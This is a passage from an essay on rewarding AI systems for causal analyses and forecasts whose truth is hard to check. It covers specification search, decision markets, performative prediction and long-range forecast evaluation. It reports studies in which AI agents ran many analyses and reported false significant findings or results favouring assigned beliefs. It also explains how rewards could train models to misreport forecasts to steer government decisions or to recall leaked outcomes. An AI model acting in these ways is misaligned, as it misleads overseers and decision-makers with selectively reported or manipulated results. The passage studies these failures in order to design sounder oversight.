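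These demands expose claims that have no analysis behind them, but they become less useful if a developer rewards a model for meeting them. Suppose the model is rewarded whenever its estimated effect ranks first among 20 places. If the policy did nothing, a single analysis would still pass 5% of the time, and a model that tried 20 unrelated analyses would have a 64% chance of at least one passing. Real analyses overlap, which lowers that chance, but the model can try many more than 20. Three options each for the comparison group, the starting year, the outcome, the predictors and the cut-off for poor matches give 243 combinations.

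This reward is unanchored for the policy's effect, because an honest report of "no effect" usually receives no reward. Rewarding a high E-value would be no better, because the model would learn to exaggerate. Claiming a 50% drop instead of a 25% drop raises the E-value from 2 to 3.4.

Searching for a comparison group can produce too many false positives even when the search ignores the estimated effect. Hoshino and Nakano (2026), in *Valid Tests and Confidence Intervals in Difference-in-Differences*, simulated a policy with no effect and five valid comparison groups. With a group fixed in advance, a standard 5% test gave false positives 5% of the time. When they picked the group that best matched the treated units' past, and reported it only if it passed a test for earlier differences in trend, the rate was 20.9%. With ten groups, it was 35.6%. This can happen because the chance fluctuations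 that decide which group matches best can be related to that group's estimated effect.

They also reanalysed data on police officers posted to guard Jewish institutions in Buenos Aires after a terrorist attack in 1994. The best-matching comparison suggested 0.078 fewer car thefts per block per month, with a 95% interval from 0.031 to 0.124 fewer. After they accounted for how they had chosen the comparison, the interval widened to between 0.123 fewer and 0.043 more, which includes no effect. In the same paper, the evidence that community health centres reduced deaths among older Americans remained after the same correction.

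### Evidence from AI analysts

AI agents already search in this way when their instructions favour a positive finding. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave agents data from simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect, and asked for one "compelling, defensible finding". GPT-6-Luna reported a statistically significant result in 97 of 99 datasets, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 54%. On data from three real studies, with a treatment that could not have had any effect, Luna reported significant results 97% of the time.

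A final report may not show that its result was picked from many analyses. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, assigned agents opposing beliefs about questions such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Every agent got the same data, was told to analyse it rigorously, tried 100 analyses, and chose one to report. Each run cost about $1.68. The reported results tended to favour the assigned belief, even after the researchers had scrambled the immigration data to remove any real relationship. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the reports, and a majority of human experts approved 78% of a sample.

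Agents don't always respond this strongly. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), researchers told two coding agents to choose the defensible result that best supported a hypothesis. The share of significant estimates in the favoured direction rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, both within the margin of error. But *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) reports that an agent used commercially to analyse product experiments sometimes advised users to remove days with unfavourable results.

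None of these experiments trained a model to pass the checks. A model trained that way would have a direct incentive to search, whatever its instructions.

### Limiting the search

One remedy is to fix the analysis before the outcomes are available. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on randomised experiments with no true effect. When language models could revise their analysis after seeing its result, 11.1% of their final reports were false positives. The rate was 6.8%, about the same as with no search, when they had to fix the analysis of each batch of data before seeing its outcomes.

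Synthetic control suits this rule because choosing the weights requires no data from after the policy. An overseer could have the model submit its weights on the day a law takes effect. This protection is weaker for older policies, since a language model may have read about what happened later, such as California's cigarette sales, during training.

To check a finished analysis, Miao and colleagues propose comparing its reported result with the results of thousands of other defensible analyses that agents generate from the same data. The m-value is roughly the share of those analyses with a result at least as extreme. Building the comparison set for the immigration question cost them about $100. A low m-value suggests selective reporting, but a typical result isn't necessarily true, because most of the analyses may share the same hidden bias.

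Gunsilius and colleagues rerun the agent itself on random subsamples of the data to see whether it chooses the same analysis when the result looks less favourable. Adjusting the p-values for this behaviour cut Luna's false positives from 98% to 5.1%, but the adjusted test detected a real effect only 49% of the time, compared with 79% for a test fixed in advance. The method needs many independent units, so it can't be applied to a policy with one treated state.

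When only one state, such as California, has adopted a policy, an overseer could run the whole agent, including its search, on each untreated state as if it had adopted the policy too. If the agent also reports a large effect for Virginia and Delaware, its result for California is little evidence of a real effect. The overseer would need to disguise the names and dates, because otherwise the agent could search harder for an effect in California than in states it knows did not adopt the policy.

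The same setup can supply a better reward. The model predicts each state's outcome without the programme, Y(0), and the developer scores the predictions by squared error on the untreated states, where Y(0) is known. As with claims picked at random for trials, the model must not be able to tell which prediction will go unscored. The reward is then anchored for Y(0) in untreated states, but it is anchored for California's Y(0) only if, among states with the same recorded history, those that adopted the programme would on average have had the same outcomes without it as those that did not.

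## Forecasts conditional on a decision

An overseer who wants advice before a policy decision could ask an AI system for two forecasts: how many people will die if the government adopts the policy, and how many if it doesn't. Once the government decides, the overseer can score the forecast for the chosen option against the actual number of deaths and cancel the other, so each forecast has some chance of being scored. But even if the model answers both questions honestly, the difference between its answers may not equal the policy's effect.

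### Why a mask mandate can appear to cost lives

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad et al., 2021) uses mask mandates in a pandemic to explain the problem. Mandates may reduce deaths, but a high death toll also makes a mandate more likely. Even a forecaster convinced that masks save lives might therefore predict more deaths with a mandate than without one.

Suppose a pandemic is equally likely to be severe or mild:

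| | Severe pandemic | Mild pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths without a mandate | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| Deaths with a mandate | 360,000 | 180,000 |
| Chance that the government adopts one | 80% | 20% |

The mandate saves 40,000 lives in a severe pandemic and 20,000 in a mild one, or 30,000 on average. But if the government adopts a mandate, there is an 80% chance that the pandemic is severe, and if it doesn't, there is only a 20% chance. The honest forecasts are therefore

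deaths if there is a mandate = 0.8 × 360,000 + 0.2 × 180,000 = 324,000

deaths if there is no mandate = 0.2 × 400,000 + 0.8 × 200,000 = 240,000

Anyone who reads the difference as the mandate's effect will conclude that it costs 84,000 lives.

A proper scoring rule doesn't help, because it rewards these two numbers. If the government always adopted a mandate, deaths would average 270,000. But the overseer scores this forecast only when there is a mandate, and most of those pandemics are severe, so a model that reported 270,000 would do worse under squared error than one that reported 324,000. The reward is anchored for the average of Y(1) in the cases where the government adopts a mandate, but it is unanchored for the mandate's effect.

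If everyone can see how severe the pandemic is before the decision, the overseer can ask for separate forecasts for severe and mild pandemics. The differences are then the correct 40,000 and 20,000. Karger and colleagues instead ask forecasters to imagine that the government imposes the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. This elicits the effect, but no outcome can settle the question, so they score forecasters against one another.

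### Steering the decision

In 1999, the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, which use conditional forecasts to make choices. Traders bet on an outcome, such as a company's share price, in a separate market for each option. The decision-maker uses the prices to pick an option, and the organiser refunds bets on the others. Hanson calls government by this method futarchy. Voters would choose the goals, and the government would use market prices to identify the policies most likely to achieve them. Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom* (2026) reports that 22 DAOs, which are organisations that run on cryptocurrency software, now use decision markets to govern a total of $50.5 million.

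Decision markets have a second fault, which would remain even if the pandemic's severity were public. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3. She earns money by improving on the previous forecast for whichever option the company picks.

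If she is honest, the company picks wind, and she earns nothing because she hasn't improved the wind forecast. If she claims that wind has no chance of making a profit, the company picks solar, and she can expect to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast. The company ends up with the worse investment, and she loses no points for her false claim about wind because nobody ever tests it.

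An AI adviser working alone can have an even stronger incentive to misreport its estimates. Suppose it estimates a 60% chance of success for programme A and a 5% chance for programme B. The government runs the programme with the higher forecast, and the developer applies the Brier penalty to the forecast for that programme. If the model reports its actual estimates, the government runs A, and the expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the model reports 0% for A and 5% for B, the government runs B, and the expected penalty falls to 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Training on this reward would therefore train the model to steer governments towards programmes whose results are easy to predict, including those that are almost certain to fail.

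### Choosing at random

Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can reward honest forecasts about every option only if the decision-maker gives every option some chance of being chosen. If an option has no chance, two experts who disagree only about that option expect the same reward from any given report, so the same report is best for both.

Their remedy is to choose by lottery and divide the score by the probability of the option that the lottery picked. Suppose the government runs the programme with the higher forecast with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. If the expected penalties for the model's two forecasts are a and b, and A has the higher forecast, the expected total is

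0.9 × (a / 0.9) + 0.1 × (b / 0.1) = a + b

If B has the higher forecast, the 0.9 and 0.1 change places, but the total is still a + b. The model can't gain by changing which programme the government favours, so it can only reduce its expected penalty by making each forecast as accurate as possible:

| Forecasts for A and B | Expected penalty if the government always follows the higher forecast | Expected penalty with the lottery |
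|---|---|---|
| 60% and 5% (honest) | 0.24 | 0.2875 |
| 0% and 5% (steering) | 0.0475 | 0.6475 |

Dividing by the probability of the choice is the same correction that researchers make with the propensity score. It would also fix the mask forecasts if the 80% and 20% came from real lotteries. The scorer would divide the penalty for the mandate forecast by 0.8 in severe pandemics and by 0.2 in mild ones. Both kinds of pandemic would then count equally, and the best report would be 270,000. The same method gives 300,000 without a mandate, so the difference is the correct 30,000. But governments don't draw lots, and nobody knows the exact probability that a government would have made a different choice.

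The lottery sometimes requires the decision-maker to take the option that looks worse. In the mask example, a government that would otherwise always adopt a mandate has to skip it 10% of the time, which leads to an average of 3,000 additional deaths per pandemic. Chen and colleagues note that the probability of the preferred option can be as close to one as the decision-maker likes, as long as it stays below one. Cutting the chance of skipping the mandate to 1% would reduce the average to 300 additional deaths.

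But this makes the score much noisier. Suppose each forecast would score exactly 1 if tested, before weighting. With a 50/50 lottery, the weighted score is always 2. With odds of 0.9 and 0.1, it is usually 1.11 but occasionally 10, with a standard deviation of about 2.7. With 0.99 and 0.01, it is usually 1.01 but occasionally 100, with a standard deviation of about 9.8. A developer would then need about 14 times as many decisions to measure the average score as precisely as with the 0.9 and 0.1 lottery, and few governments make that many similar decisions.

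The decision-maker can avoid the lottery by asking a single expert only for a recommendation. If a model receives a fixed reward whenever the programme it recommends succeeds, its expected reward is highest when it recommends the programme with the best chance of success. Chen and colleagues show that this approach works for a broad class of preferences, including a preference for the highest expected value. The overseer learns which option the model rates highest, but gets no trustworthy estimate of how much better it is than the others.

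### Can decision markets do without the lottery?

Hanson has long acknowledged that conditional prices can mislead, and calls the problem decision selection bias. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015), an early criticism of decision markets, gives an example in which the choice of president has no effect on the risk of a nuclear attack, but the risk still differs depending on who wins. One natural response is to let the market make the decision, so that a politician's private knowledge or motives can't influence it.

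*Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (Dynomight, 2025) argues that this doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a market must choose which of two coins to flip. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin that has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Contracts pay $1 for heads, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price, and traders who bet on the other coin get their money back. Coin A is the better choice, but traders will pay more for B if they expect to learn which way it lands before the market closes. They win if B always lands heads, and if it always lands tails, its price collapses and they get a refund.

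Bolton Bailey, a user of the forecasting site Manifold, set up this market. The truth about coin B was due to come out a day before the market closed. Traders pushed B up to about 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*.

The prices in that market correct themselves before the decision, because by then everyone knows what kind of coin B is. Dynomight therefore proposed a second version. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes at once and a 1 in 30 chance that the organiser reveals coin B's type. The two events are equally likely to come first, so the fair price U of a B contract satisfies

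U = ½ × 0.59 + ½ × (0.59 + 0.41 × U)

The first term covers an early close, when the organiser flips B without anyone knowing its type. In the second, either B turns out to always land heads or traders get back the price they paid. The solution is a price of about 74 cents for B, compared with 60 for A, so if the market closes early, the wrong coin is chosen. Here that lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but the loss can be larger. If B had a 50% chance of always landing heads, it would still trade at 67 cents, and choosing it would lower the chance of heads by 10 points.

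In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that both coin markets give badly biased prices. He blames new information that arrives after traders set a price but before someone decides. He proposes letting people with inside information trade, and announcing the decision just before making it. In the second coin market, he would open a new market just before each possible decision time, with the options of flipping A, flipping B or waiting. Nobody could learn anything between the price and the choice, so B would trade at 59 cents.

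Dynomight also argues, more generally, that no payout formula with refunds can make every trader bid their true estimate. When the organiser refunds bets on a rejected option, no payout depends on what would have happened under that option, so two traders who disagree only about that will pay the same price. Even without a scheduled announcement, a high closing price suggests that other traders know something good about the option. The commenter So8res replied that this can't justify the bid that pushes an option into first place, because a trader who makes that bid without believing in the option should expect to lose money. Dynomight agreed that someone who knows they are the last bidder should bid honestly, but worried that everyone would then wait until the last moment.

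Dynomight proves that no refund scheme works for every possible set of beliefs, and Hanson describes conditions under which the bias disappears. Both claims can be true, but Dynomight and Hanson disagree about how often real decisions meet those conditions. The Manifold article argues that the coin problem arises only under artificial conditions and compares it to gerrymandering, a flaw that careful design can limit. That seems too optimistic, because the bias in the mask example requires only that the government learn how bad the pandemic is after traders set their prices.

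In *Mantic Monday*, Alexander (2026) suggests a second pair of markets, in which traders predict the prices that the original pair will have on the day before the decision. If everyone knows the pandemic's severity by then, those prices will be 360,000 and 400,000 deaths in a severe pandemic, and 180,000 and 200,000 in a mild one. Today's predictions would be the averages, 270,000 and 300,000, which give the correct effect. Both prices will exist whatever the government decides, so the new markets don't need refunds. But if the government has hospital data that traders haven't seen, its decision will still reveal something about severity, and the bias will return.

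In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson also suggests a lottery in which a futarchy randomly rejects about 5% of the changes it would otherwise accept, because cancelling a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. In the mask example, this barely helps if the market pays out after every rejection. The forecast without a mandate rises only from 240,000 to about 246,000, because ordinary rejections outnumber random ones by 20 to 1.

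A commenter on that post pointed out that the market may need to count only the random decisions. A market that paid out only after random rejections would forecast 360,000 deaths without a mandate, compared with 324,000 under one. The difference of 36,000 is the correct average effect in the pandemics where the government would want a mandate. However, it would pay out in only 2.5% of pandemics.

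An overseer of an AI system can meet Hanson's conditions more easily than the organiser of a public market. The overseer can give the model all the information the decision-maker will use, and make sure nothing new arrives before the decision. The conditional forecasts should then match the average potential outcomes in cases with the same information. The model still has an incentive to steer the decision, however, and if it advises alone, it has no rivals to correct a false forecast before the decision, as other traders can in a market.

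### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also affect the outcome by changing how people behave. Machine-learning researchers call this performative prediction. Suppose an AI system publishes a probability p that a bank will fail. Depositors read it and some withdraw their money, so the real probability of failure becomes 0.2 + 0.6p. The only forecast that matches its own result is 50%, but it gets the worst possible expected Brier score:

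| Published forecast | Resulting chance of failure | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

Even an accurate forecast has an expected Brier penalty of q(1 − q), where q is the real probability. A forecaster normally can't affect this penalty, but here the model can reduce it by making the outcome more predictable. The reduction is larger than the added penalty for the model's inaccuracy.

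There may also be several accurate forecasts. Suppose depositors ignore any forecast up to 50% but panic at anything higher, and the bank's chance of failure is 10% without a panic and 90% with one. Forecasts of 10% and 90% are both accurate, and each has an expected penalty of 0.09, so the score doesn't favor the one that would probably save the bank. If the chance of failure in a panic were 95%, the model would get a better score by forecasting 95%, which would help cause the failure.

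In other cases, no forecast is accurate. Suppose the probability of an outbreak is 80%, but the government will take precautions that cut it to 20% if the forecast is above 50%. Any forecast above 50% is then too high, and any other forecast is too low.

A developer can restore a single best answer by keeping a random sample of forecasts secret until the outcome is known, and scoring only those. If the model can't tell which forecasts will stay secret, it is rewarded for predicting what happens when nobody sees a forecast. But that answer may be wrong once people read it. For example, a bank might have a 30% chance of failing if no forecast is published, and a 38% chance if a forecast of 30% is published. The model's best report is still 30%. Publishing is a decision that affects the bank, and scores on secret forecasts can't measure that effect.

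## Judging long-range forecasts before they resolve

An overseer who can't wait for a long-range forecast to resolve has to judge it by other evidence, such as the forecaster's record on short-range questions, how earlier long-range forecasts turned out, or early signs of the outcome. This evidence supports the forecast only if some additional assumption holds.

### Short-range track records

An overseer who trusts a track record assumes that people who forecast well over three years also forecast well over eighty. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, gives some evidence on this assumption. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and domain experts. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares participants' accuracy on those questions with their views on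 long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The participants' records therefore don't help an overseer choose between the experts' 6% chance of extinction by 2100 and the superforecasters' 1%. But they don't show that short-range skill is useless at long range. Nobody can measure long-range accuracy yet, so the institute could only compare short-range accuracy with long-range forecasts. Suppose the best estimate from today's evidence is 3%, and skilled and unskilled forecasters both average 3%, but the skilled forecasters' answers range from 2% to 4% and the unskilled forecasters' from 0% to 6%. The skilled forecasters tend to be closer to the best estimate, yet short-range accuracy doesn't correlate with how high or low the forecasts are.

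Luck also weakens the correlation. If half the variation in participants' accuracy scores came from luck, a true correlation of 0.3 would be measured as about 0.21 (0.3 × √0.5). The participants were also all fairly good forecasters. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, while a sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

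Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

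A rule that always predicts no change has also been right about human extinction so far, but this is very little evidence about the risk. If a 6% risk were spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, humanity would have a 99.76% chance of surviving the first three years, compared with 99.96% for a 1% risk. Three years of survival therefore favour the lower forecast by a factor of only 1.002.

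The result was clearer for AI progress, where domain experts did better than superforecasters. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. The same unexpectedly fast progress explains all four results, so multiplying the experts' advantage across them, which gives odds of about 65 to 1 in their favour, far overstates the evidence.

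These results are some reason to prefer the experts' view of how fast AI is improving. They are weaker evidence about extinction, which also depends on what people do with powerful AI and whether they can control it. The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Their median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes, while the superforecasters' was 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

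### Forecasts that have come due after decades

Forecasts from decades ago give a more direct test of long-range skill. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored predictions that Tetlock collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The forecasters estimated how likely particular countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, they also answered questions about border changes and secessions. Lower Brier scores are better:

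| 25-year forecasts | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists in the topic | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Same probability for every case, equal to the real frequency | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| No change | 0.12 | 0.23 |

The third row is a demanding comparison because nobody knew the real frequency in advance. On nuclear weapons, specialists' 25-year forecasts averaged 72% for countries that became declared nuclear powers and 9% for those that didn't. The other forecasters' averages were 52% and 13%.

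In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) also measured how well the forecasts ranked the cases. The score is the chance that a case where the event happened had a higher forecast than a case where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. On nuclear weapons, specialists scored 0.98 at 5 years and 0.97 at 25, while the other forecasters fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, both groups fell from about 0.86 to 0.75. One explanation is that a country needs certain resources and motives to build a bomb, and specialists know what to look for, whereas borders change for many local reasons.

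Long-range forecasting skill therefore exists on at least one topic, but expertise did not help on the other. The evidence is limited because only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving topics to give forecasters a fair chance, and they warn against sweeping conclusions.

A ranking of forecasters can depend heavily on one event, as it did with forecasts of nuclear war. In 1997, specialists in nuclear proliferation gave a 5% chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years, and the other forecasters gave 13%. None were used, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if nuclear weapons had been used before 2007, the average penalty over the 10- and 25-year forecasts would have been 0.85 for the specialists and 0.73 for the others. Twenty-five years without nuclear war also don't prove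 that the risk was small, because even with a 5% risk each year, the chance of getting through them would have been 0.95²⁵, or about 28%.

Most old forecasts are harder to use. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, notes that historical long-range forecasts are often too imprecise to mark as right or wrong. Even when a forecast is precise, the agency that measured the predicted quantity may have stopped measuring it.

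### Rescoring a forecast with the right inputs

A forecast can also fail because one of its inputs was wrong. Climate models, for example, calculate warming from assumed future emissions, which climate scientists can't be expected to predict. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections, the oldest from 1970, with later temperatures. Ten agreed to within the margin of error.

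They then scored the projections again by warming per unit of radiative forcing, the extra heat that greenhouse gases and other influences trap:

warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

Here 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, in watts per square metre. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections agreed with observations. James Hansen's 1988 projection, in the scenario he considered most plausible, overestimated warming by 54%, but forcing in that scenario also grew 27% faster than actual forcing. Since 1.54/1.27 is about 1.21, the model's warming per unit of forcing was about 21% too high, which is within the margin of error.

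Rescoring doesn't always help a forecaster. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change. The average was 0.69 both before and after rescoring. One 1970 projection fell from 0.91 to 0.41. It probably exaggerated warming per unit of forcing because it ignored the time the oceans take to heat up, but it also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made its forcing too low. Before rescoring, the two errors had largely cancelled out. The rise from 10 to 14 also calls for some caution, because uncertainty about past forcing widens the margin of error and makes it easier for a projection to agree with observations.

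An overseer could ask an AI system to state the assumptions behind a long-range forecast, so that a later scorer can tell whether an error came from bad reasoning or bad assumptions. The system must record those assumptions before the outcome is known. Otherwise, it could attribute almost any failure to an assumption chosen afterward.

### The surrogate index

For the long-term effect of a treatment, researchers can use early results to estimate what they can't yet measure. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine two datasets. In a recent trial, researchers know who got the treatment and what happened to them early on, but not the long-term outcome. An older dataset contains the same early measurements and the long-term outcome, but not the treatment. The early measurements S are called surrogates, and X stands for characteristics recorded before treatment.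 The older data give the average long-term outcome Y for each combination:

index(S, X) = E[Y | S, X]

Researchers calculate this index for everyone in the trial. With random assignment, the estimate is

long-term effect = average index of treated people − average index of untreated people

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California. They treated Riverside as the new trial and used three other places as the older data. Over nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate in Riverside by 6.4 percentage points. They then asked how much of the early data they would have needed to estimate this:

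| Quarters of data | Average effect so far | Surrogate index estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

The programme's effect was large at first and then faded, so anyone who assumed that it would last would have overestimated the long-term effect. The index came close to the nine-year effect with six quarters of data. But researchers needed the nine-year results to know that six quarters were enough, and another kind of programme might need more. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a library of indices that researchers have already checked against long-term results.

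The key assumption, surrogacy, is that among people with the same surrogates and characteristics, the long-term outcome doesn't depend on who got the treatment. The surrogates must capture every way the treatment affects the outcome. The two datasets can't test this, because neither contains both the treatment and the long-term outcome.

When surrogacy fails, the index can even get the direction of the effect wrong. Suppose a heart drug improves a blood test after one year but also slowly damages the kidneys:

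| | Good test result | Survival after a good result | Survival after a bad result | Overall ten-year survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the drug | 40% | 90% | 70% | 78% |
| With the drug, according to the index | 70% | 90% | 70% | 84% |
| With the drug, in reality | 70% | 80% | 60% | 74% |

The index predicts that the drug raises survival by 6 points, but the drug actually lowers it by 4. If a developer rewarded an AI system for matching the index, the system would learn to recommend the harmful drug.

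Researchers can reduce this risk by measuring more surrogates. In the example, a kidney test might reveal the damage. Athey and colleagues describe an online advert that gets many clicks but no extra purchases. The advert looks successful if researchers measure only clicks, but less so if they also measure how long people spend on the seller's website. Researchers can also ask how large an unmeasured effect would have to be to change the conclusion. The drug's predicted benefit disappears if kidney damage lowers survival by 6 points. Athey and colleagues prove that the data are compatible with any average effect if the outcome can take any value and researchers assume no limit on unmeasured effects.

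The method also assumes comparability, which means that the same surrogates and characteristics predict the same long-term outcome in both datasets. This assumption is harder to believe over longer horizons. For example, to link a school programme to earnings at age 50, researchers need data on people who left school decades ago, when the same exam results may have led to different jobs.

### Questions that would change a long-range forecast

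No older dataset links early events to human extinction, so forecasters have to judge for themselves what they could learn from early events. Argument alone may not settle much, since Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion in the tournament barely moved either side.

In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all domain experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers they expected to change their estimates the most. The expected change is

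P(yes) × |estimate if yes − estimate now| + P(no) × |estimate if no − estimate now|

Suppose a concerned forecaster's estimate on a long-range question is 20%, and she thinks a certain AI capability has a 30% chance of appearing by 2030. Her estimate would rise to 34% if the capability appeared and fall to 14% if it didn't, so the expected size of the change is 0.3 × 14 + 0.7 × 6 = 8.4 percentage points. An event that would raise her estimate to 80%, but has only a 1% chance of happening, is much less useful. Its expected change is about 1.2 points, because it almost certainly won't happen and its absence would barely lower her estimate.

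Suppose a sceptic gives the capability a 5% chance, and would raise his estimate of catastrophe from 0.12% to 0.6% if it appeared. If it does appear, an overseer can score both near-term forecasts, and the concerned forecaster, who gave it a 30% chance, will get the better score. But the concerned forecaster would then put the chance of catastrophe at 34% and the sceptic would put it at 0.6%, and nothing that happened by 2030 would show which of them had updated by the right amount.

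As a coherence test, the overseer can check that a forecaster's estimates of the catastrophe's probability given a "yes" and given a "no" to the early question, weighted by how likely each answer is, average to the current estimate. Karger and colleagues suggest scoring judgments about how informative a question is by whether forecasters can predict one another's answers. Neither check tests whether the early event is linked to the catastrophe. If a developer rewarded an AI system for finding questions with a large expected change in its forecast, the system could claim that every answer would change its forecast.

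The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%. The outcome will provide some evidence of how well they judge AI progress, but much less evidence of whether such AI would cause extinction.

### Training models on events that resolve soon

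An AI system can get far more feedback than a human forecaster, because developers can train it on thousands of events that have already happened. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (January 2026) trained the open-weight model Qwen3-32B this way in *Future-as-Label*, using a proper scoring rule and letting the model read only news from before the date of each forecast. The 5,120 training forecasts dated from July 2024 to January 2025, and all the test forecasts came later.

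Training improved the model's Brier score on 293 Metaculus questions from 0.247 to 0.179. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25, so the original model was barely better than that. The trained model also beat a model seven times its size that had not received this training, which scored 0.211. Training also reduced the model's average calibration error from about 22 percentage points to 10.

The training events resolved within days or weeks, so the reward is tied to real outcomes only for forecasts over those periods. Training improves a forecast for 2050 only if the habits it reinforces also help at long range. Some probably do, such as giving moderate probabilities when evidence is weak, but others could hurt. For example, most things stay the same over a few weeks, so training can teach a model to expect little change. In the border forecasts that Tetlock and colleagues scored, always predicting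 no change had a penalty of 0.10 over 5 years but 0.23 over 25.

### How models compare with superforecasters

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write 1,499 questions about events in late 2025. Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134 and GPT-5 scored 0.149. About 29% of the events happened, so answering 29% every time would have scored about 0.21. The models clearly had some skill, but these scores don't show how superforecasters would have done on the same questions. Bosse and colleagues cite earlier research in which models with suitable tools approached or matched human forecasters.

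Comparing models directly with superforecasters requires both to answer the same questions. ForecastBench, a benchmark introduced by Karger, Bastani and colleagues, publishes scores for both. On its questions from prediction markets, the superforecasters score 75.6 out of 100. *The copier line* explains the formula the benchmark uses to compare each forecast with the market price. Under that formula, a program that only copied the market price would score about 72.3. A model could therefore come within about three points of the superforecasters without adding anything to what traders already knew. The superforecasters' score is also based on only 57 resolved market questions.

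If a model clearly beat superforecasters on short-range questions, its record would be a good reason to trust its next short-range forecast. But as with the tournament's participants, that record would not show whether the model's estimate for 2100 was better than the superforecasters'.

### When the answer leaks into the test

In a backtest, developers ask a model about past events as if they were still in the future. They can score its answers at once, but the test works only if the model doesn't know what happened. The model may have read about the outcome during training, or it may find an article published or updated after the supposed date of the forecast. The choice of question can also reveal the answer. For example, few people would ask whether an obscure bank will fail in March unless they knew it had got into trouble.

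Turtel and colleagues used only events that resolved after the original model's training data ended. They removed articles with unclear dates and wrote each question from information available before the forecast. Later information could still leak in, for example if a publisher updated an article but kept its original date.

Another protection is to save the evidence before anyone knows the outcome. Bosse and colleagues had AI agents research their questions in October 2025, then gave the saved research to each forecasting model. This let them test Gemini 3 Pro on the same evidence as GPT-5, even though Gemini 3 Pro came out after the research was finished. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues built a fixed library of 15 million documents for 1,417 questions about past events. Their test can detect differences in Brier score as small as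 0.004.

A fixed library stops a model from looking up the answer, but not from remembering it. If a model remembered the outcomes of a tenth of the questions and answered those perfectly, its average penalty would fall by about a tenth. For a model with an average penalty of 0.149, that is an improvement of 0.015, the same as the gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. With a test as sensitive as Liptay and colleagues', even remembering 3% of the answers could look like a real difference in skill.

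Leaked outcomes do more damage in training than in testing. If recalling outcomes earns the highest reward, training teaches the model to rely on recall, which is useless for events that haven't happened. Developers can check for this by comparing the model's accuracy on events from just before and just after its training data ends. A sudden drop suggests that the model was recalling outcomes.

### Models that have read only old text

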